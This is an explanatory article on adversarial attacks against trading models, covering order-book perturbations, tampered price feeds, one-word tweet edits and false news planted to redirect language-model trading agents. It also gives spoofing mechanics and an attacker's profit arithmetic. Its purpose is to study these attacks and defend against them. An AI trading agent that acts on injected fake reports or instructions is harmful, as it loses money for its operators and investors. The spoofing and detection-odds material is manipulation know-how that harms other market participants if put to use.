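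## From laboratory attacks to trading systems

A loan applicant can change her own form, which only the lender sees. A trading model uses prices, orders and news that thousands of other traders can also see. To change those inputs, an attacker has to trade, publish something or break into a data feed.

| Input | How an attacker changes it | Cost and risk | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting buy and sell orders | Places orders and cancels them | Capital, fees, and the chance that someone accepts an order | Other traders and the exchange |
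| Market price | Buys or sells | The full price of each trade | Everyone |
| A broker's price feed | Breaks into the feed, or runs it | A serious crime, but no trading costs | That broker's customers |
| News and social media | Publishes a post | Almost nothing | Every reader |

An attacker targeting a trading model doesn't know the correct forecast in advance, because it is a future price. The attack can also change that price. Tricking a credit model into giving a borrower a better score doesn't make her more likely to repay, but if fake orders lead enough trading models to forecast a rise and buy, the price goes up and their forecast is correct for a while.

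### Turning orders into a perturbation

An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked models that forecast prices from this list. They used data on Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from autumn 2019. Every hundredth of a second, they took the ten best prices on each side and averaged them, weighting each price $p_i$ by the number of shares $s_i$ waiting at it:

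$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

A model reads 6,000 of these size-weighted averages, covering one minute, and predicts whether the price will rise, fall or barely move over the next ten seconds.

Suppose traders want to buy 30,000 shares at an average of $8.98 and sell 30,000 at an average of $9.02. The average price, weighted by the number of shares, is $9.00. If an attacker offers another 600 shares at $9.06, the weighted average rises by 0.06 cents. The order is worth about $5,400, and the attacker has to deliver the shares if someone accepts the offer.

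The attack can add whole numbers of shares at the 20 listed prices, but can't change the prices themselves. It works as follows:

1. Calculate how extra shares at each price and moment would change the model's loss.
2. Add orders that raise the loss, using a random step size.
3. Keep each order in the later snapshots until a trade happens at its price, when the simulation treats it as executed.
4. Recalculate the averages and the prediction.
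5. Stop when the prediction is wrong or the orders are worth more than $100,000 in total.

The table shows the share of correct predictions. The LSTM is a neural network that processes a series one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps.

| Stock and model | No attack | Random orders | Attack | Average value of attack orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear model | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
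| Ford, neural network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, linear model | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, neural network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

The models barely beat guessing, which would be right 33.3% of the time, although Goldblum and colleagues note that profitable models often have an edge of only a few percentage points. The random orders were worth over $2 million and still did much less damage than the attack on Ford. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, so the attacker could change the average only in coarse steps.

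An accuracy of 7.2%, far below guessing, was possible only because the attacker knew which way the price would move, as Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker also saw the whole minute of data before placing the first order and knew the model's parameters.

In the simulation, the estimated average cost of an attack was less than $1 before fees. Few of the fake orders were executed within the minute, and gains on those roughly offset losses. Individual attempts could still have lost large amounts. The simulation also leaves everyone else's orders unchanged, whereas real traders might react to the fake ones.

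### Attacks prepared in advance

For a more realistic test, the group calculated one fixed sequence of orders from past data and used it on later data from the same stock to make the model give a chosen prediction, such as a fall. The table shows how often this worked on Ford data, counting only cases where the model had been right and the correct answer differed from the chosen prediction.

| Model under attack | Sequence calculated on the linear model | Sequence calculated on the neural network |
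|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Neural network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The orders added about 1% to the shares in the book. The LSTM had seemed more robust than the ordinary neural network in the first test, but here it was the easiest to fool. It had probably seemed robust only because its gradient was a poor guide for the first attack's search. The results lack a comparison with random orders, and the paper doesn't calculate whether the attack would have made money.

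In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) also prepared a perturbation in advance, but their attacker is a hacker or dishonest broker who alters the price data sent to the victim's trading system instead of placing trades. The market price stays the same, and only customers of the altered feed see false prices.

The researchers took 120 samples from three days in January 2018 and used a version of BIM to find small changes that made a model predict a price increase. They combined these into one perturbation, capped its size and added it to prices from the next six weeks. It changed prices by a little over 0.02%, or 3.6 cents on a $141 share.

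Three neural networks then predicted an increase more than 92% of the time on average. Half of the test samples were real increases, however, so the networks would have predicted many increases anyway. The perturbation changed about 40% to 44% of predictions, compared with 16% to 18% for random changes of the same size. (The paper describes these figures as misclassifications, but the networks got about a third wrong without any attack, so the figures must count changed predictions.)

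A perturbation made for one network worked about as well on the other two. All three used the same training data and preprocessing code, so a bank's own model might respond differently. Comparing prices from several brokers would also expose the attack. Nehemya and colleagues point out that this costs money and that delays can make feeds disagree even when they haven't been tampered with, but a bank that already buys data from several suppliers could make the comparison fairly easily.

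Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, made adversarial trades on a simulated order book and found that they harmed some other market participants. These early studies showed that price models can be fragile, but they all used models built for research. Most newer tests concern text.

### One word in a quote tweet

Twitter users can't edit other people's posts. The attack in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, by Xie and colleagues, therefore adds a new post:

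1. Choose a real tweet about a company that the model is likely to collect.
2. Use the model's gradient to choose one word and a close synonym to replace it.
3. Post the altered text as a quote tweet, which links it to the original.
4. Let the model collect both posts and make its forecast.

In the paper's example, a tweet says that the mining company BHP expects to have details "filled in" on Tuesday. The attacker replaces "filled" with "exercised", and a model called Stocknet changes its forecast from a rise to a fall. The new sentence hardly makes sense, so a human reader might notice the change.

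The data covered 88 stocks and 57,533 tweets from 2014 and 2015. The researchers attacked Stocknet and two simpler networks, FinGRU and FinLSTM, all of which used past prices as well as tweets. The main attack, which used gradients, reversed 16% to 17% of correct forecasts. Random attacks reversed about 5% for Stocknet and FinGRU but 12% for FinLSTM, so using gradients added little against FinLSTM.

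Xie and colleagues then simulated an investor with $10,000. Each day the investor divides the money equally among the stocks that Stocknet expects to rise, and sells them the next day. After about two years, 75% of the money is left without the attack and 43% with it, an additional loss of $3,200, or 32% of the original sum.

The strategy lost a quarter of its money even without an attack, so a bank would have had little reason to use it. The simulation also omits several things that affect real losses:

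- **Other signals.** A trading desk can combine the forecast with information that the attacker doesn't control.
- **Position limits.** If Stocknet expects only one stock to rise, the investor puts everything into it.
- **Price impact and trading costs.** The investor can buy and sell any amount at the market price, without fees.
- **Source filtering.** Every quote tweet reaches the model, even if it comes from an unknown account that has posted odd sentences for months.

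In IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, one of the paper's authors says a manipulator doesn't need access to an investor's model or data. But the paper's main attack uses the model's gradient, and the paper mentions black-box attacks only as future work. The attacker earns nothing without trading, so the investor's $3,200 loss isn't the attacker's profit.

### False news for language-model agents

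Some newer trading systems give news to a general-purpose language model, which decides what to buy or sell. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested such an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. It received price data and news about one of 15 US stocks and chose whether to buy, sell or hold. The attacker added a short text and did not need the model's gradients.

Texts that tried to give the agent new instructions changed 14% of its decisions, while invented news and market information changed 62%. Two false reports, one that a chief executive had been arrested and one that a finance chief had admitted to inflating revenue, changed every decision on all 15 stocks. Removing the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest report cut its success rate to zero, but that result comes from only five runs on one stock.

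Larger models helped only partly. Five strong attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5, which was over a year old when the paper appeared. The structure of the system mattered more. When three analyst agents reported to a fourth that combined their views before the trading decision, the success rate fell from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated each other instead, the rate was 74%.

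A bank can't protect a trading agent from a false arrest report by training the model to ignore small changes in wording, because the report isn't a small change and selling would be reasonable if it were true. The bank has to confirm the report with an independent source or limit how much the agent can trade until it is confirmed.

Other recent attacks give the attacker different kinds of access:

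- Rizvani and colleagues hid changes in one day of headlines. According to Wang and Saxena, this lowered a simulated system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. The researchers also notified the owners of trading platforms.
- *AutoRedTrader* (2026) improves its false news using feedback from the victim. Wang and Saxena give its success rate on Bitcoin data as 26.67%.
- *TradeTrap* (2025) tests a whole trading agent, from its data sources to the orders it sends. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) points out that these attacks assume access to the agent's internal systems.
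- Liu and colleagues report a 93.4% success rate for an attack on financial language models such as FinBERT. They tested it on benchmarks such as Financial PhraseBank, where a changed label doesn't necessarily lead to a trade.

A changed decision may also cost the victim little. Wang and Saxena gave each simulated agent $10,000 plus the same amount in credit, and found the effect of a single false report "economically minor". In campaigns of false news, the attacker controlled the direction of the trades, but the market determined whether they made money. Two months of false good news left the agents $1,309 richer on average than they would have been without it, mostly because one stock did very well. False bad news cost them $309.

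### Spoofing and the false AP tweet

Traders have long manipulated markets without the gradient calculations used in many laboratory attacks. In spoofing, a trader places large orders without intending to trade, waits for others to react, then cancels the orders. Someone who wants to sell might place fake buy orders to make demand look strong, then sell at a higher price. The US banned spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

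Many traders watch the imbalance between the volume waiting at the best buy price, $V^b$, and at the best sell price, $V^a$:

$$I = \frac{V^b - V^a}{V^b + V^a}$$

With 4,000 shares on the buy side and 6,000 on the sell side, the imbalance is −0.2. A fake order to buy 8,000 shares raises it to +0.33. But a real seller could accept that order immediately, leaving the spoofer with 8,000 unwanted shares. Fabre and Challet (2025) explain in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* that spoofers therefore place orders further from the best price, where the orders can still influence other traders but are less likely to be filled.

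Goldblum and colleagues' attack also concentrated its orders at the edges of the order book. Gradient-based optimization had produced a version of spoofing, a known trick, so a bank or exchange that already looks for it has a starting point for detecting the attack. Fabre and Challet estimate that 31% of large orders on a cryptocurrency exchange could have spoofed the market over four days. This figure measures the opportunity for spoofing rather than intent, since an honest trader's large order can have the same effect.

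On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value. Xie and colleagues report that this happened within 60 seconds, while Wang and Saxena put it within three minutes. The fall was brief, and the $136 billion was not money the hackers earned.

Spoofing shows that people can profit by changing the inputs that other traders use, though those traders may be humans or simple programs rather than machine-learning models. The AP tweet shows that one false report from a trusted source can move a whole market, but it isn't evidence that a tweet with one word changed, posted by an unknown account, would do the same.

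### What could an attacker earn?

A spoofer's expected profit per attempt is roughly

$$qG - eL - F - dP$$

where $q$ is the chance that the victims' models make the wrong trade and $G$ is what the attacker gains if they do. The chance that someone accepts the fake orders is $e$, and the resulting loss is $L$. Fees are $F$, the chance of detection is $d$ and the penalty is $P$.

In this invented example, a trader wants to sell 20,000 shares and places fake orders to buy 10,000.

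| Part of the calculation | Assumption | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the wrong trade | 30% chance of selling for 1 cent more per share ($200) | +$60 |
| Execution of the fake orders | 10% chance of buying 10,000 shares that then fall by 2 cents ($200) | −$20 |
| Fees | Certain | −$10 |
| Detection | 1 in 10,000 chance of a $500,000 penalty | −$50 |
| Total | | −$20 |

The attack makes $30 per attempt before penalties, so it is profitable on average only if the chance of detection is below about 1 in 16,700. If the chance is 1 in 50,000, the expected profit is $20 per attempt. A program could make 1,000 attempts a day, but an exchange would notice the repeated pattern more easily.

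The attack's profit depends just as much on its success rate. If the models respond only 15% of the time, the attack makes nothing even before penalties. The prepared order sequences in Goldblum and colleagues' test succeeded between 9.5% and 40.5% of the time, so the same attack could lose money against one model and make money against another. A bank can also reduce the attacker's gain by limiting how much its model buys on one signal. If the limit halves the price rise to half a cent, the expected gain falls to $30, which only covers the fees and the execution risk.

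An attack with false news involves no fake orders, and Wang and Saxena estimate that writing a post costs less than a cent. To profit, the attacker still needs money, a broker and a position in the stock before the post appears. Wang and Saxena roughly estimate the possible gain at $10 for each agent that reacts. If the chance of detection is 1 in 1,000 and the penalty is again $500,000, at least 50 agents must react for the attack to break even. The real chance of detection may be higher, because the broker's records show who bet against the stock just before the false report.
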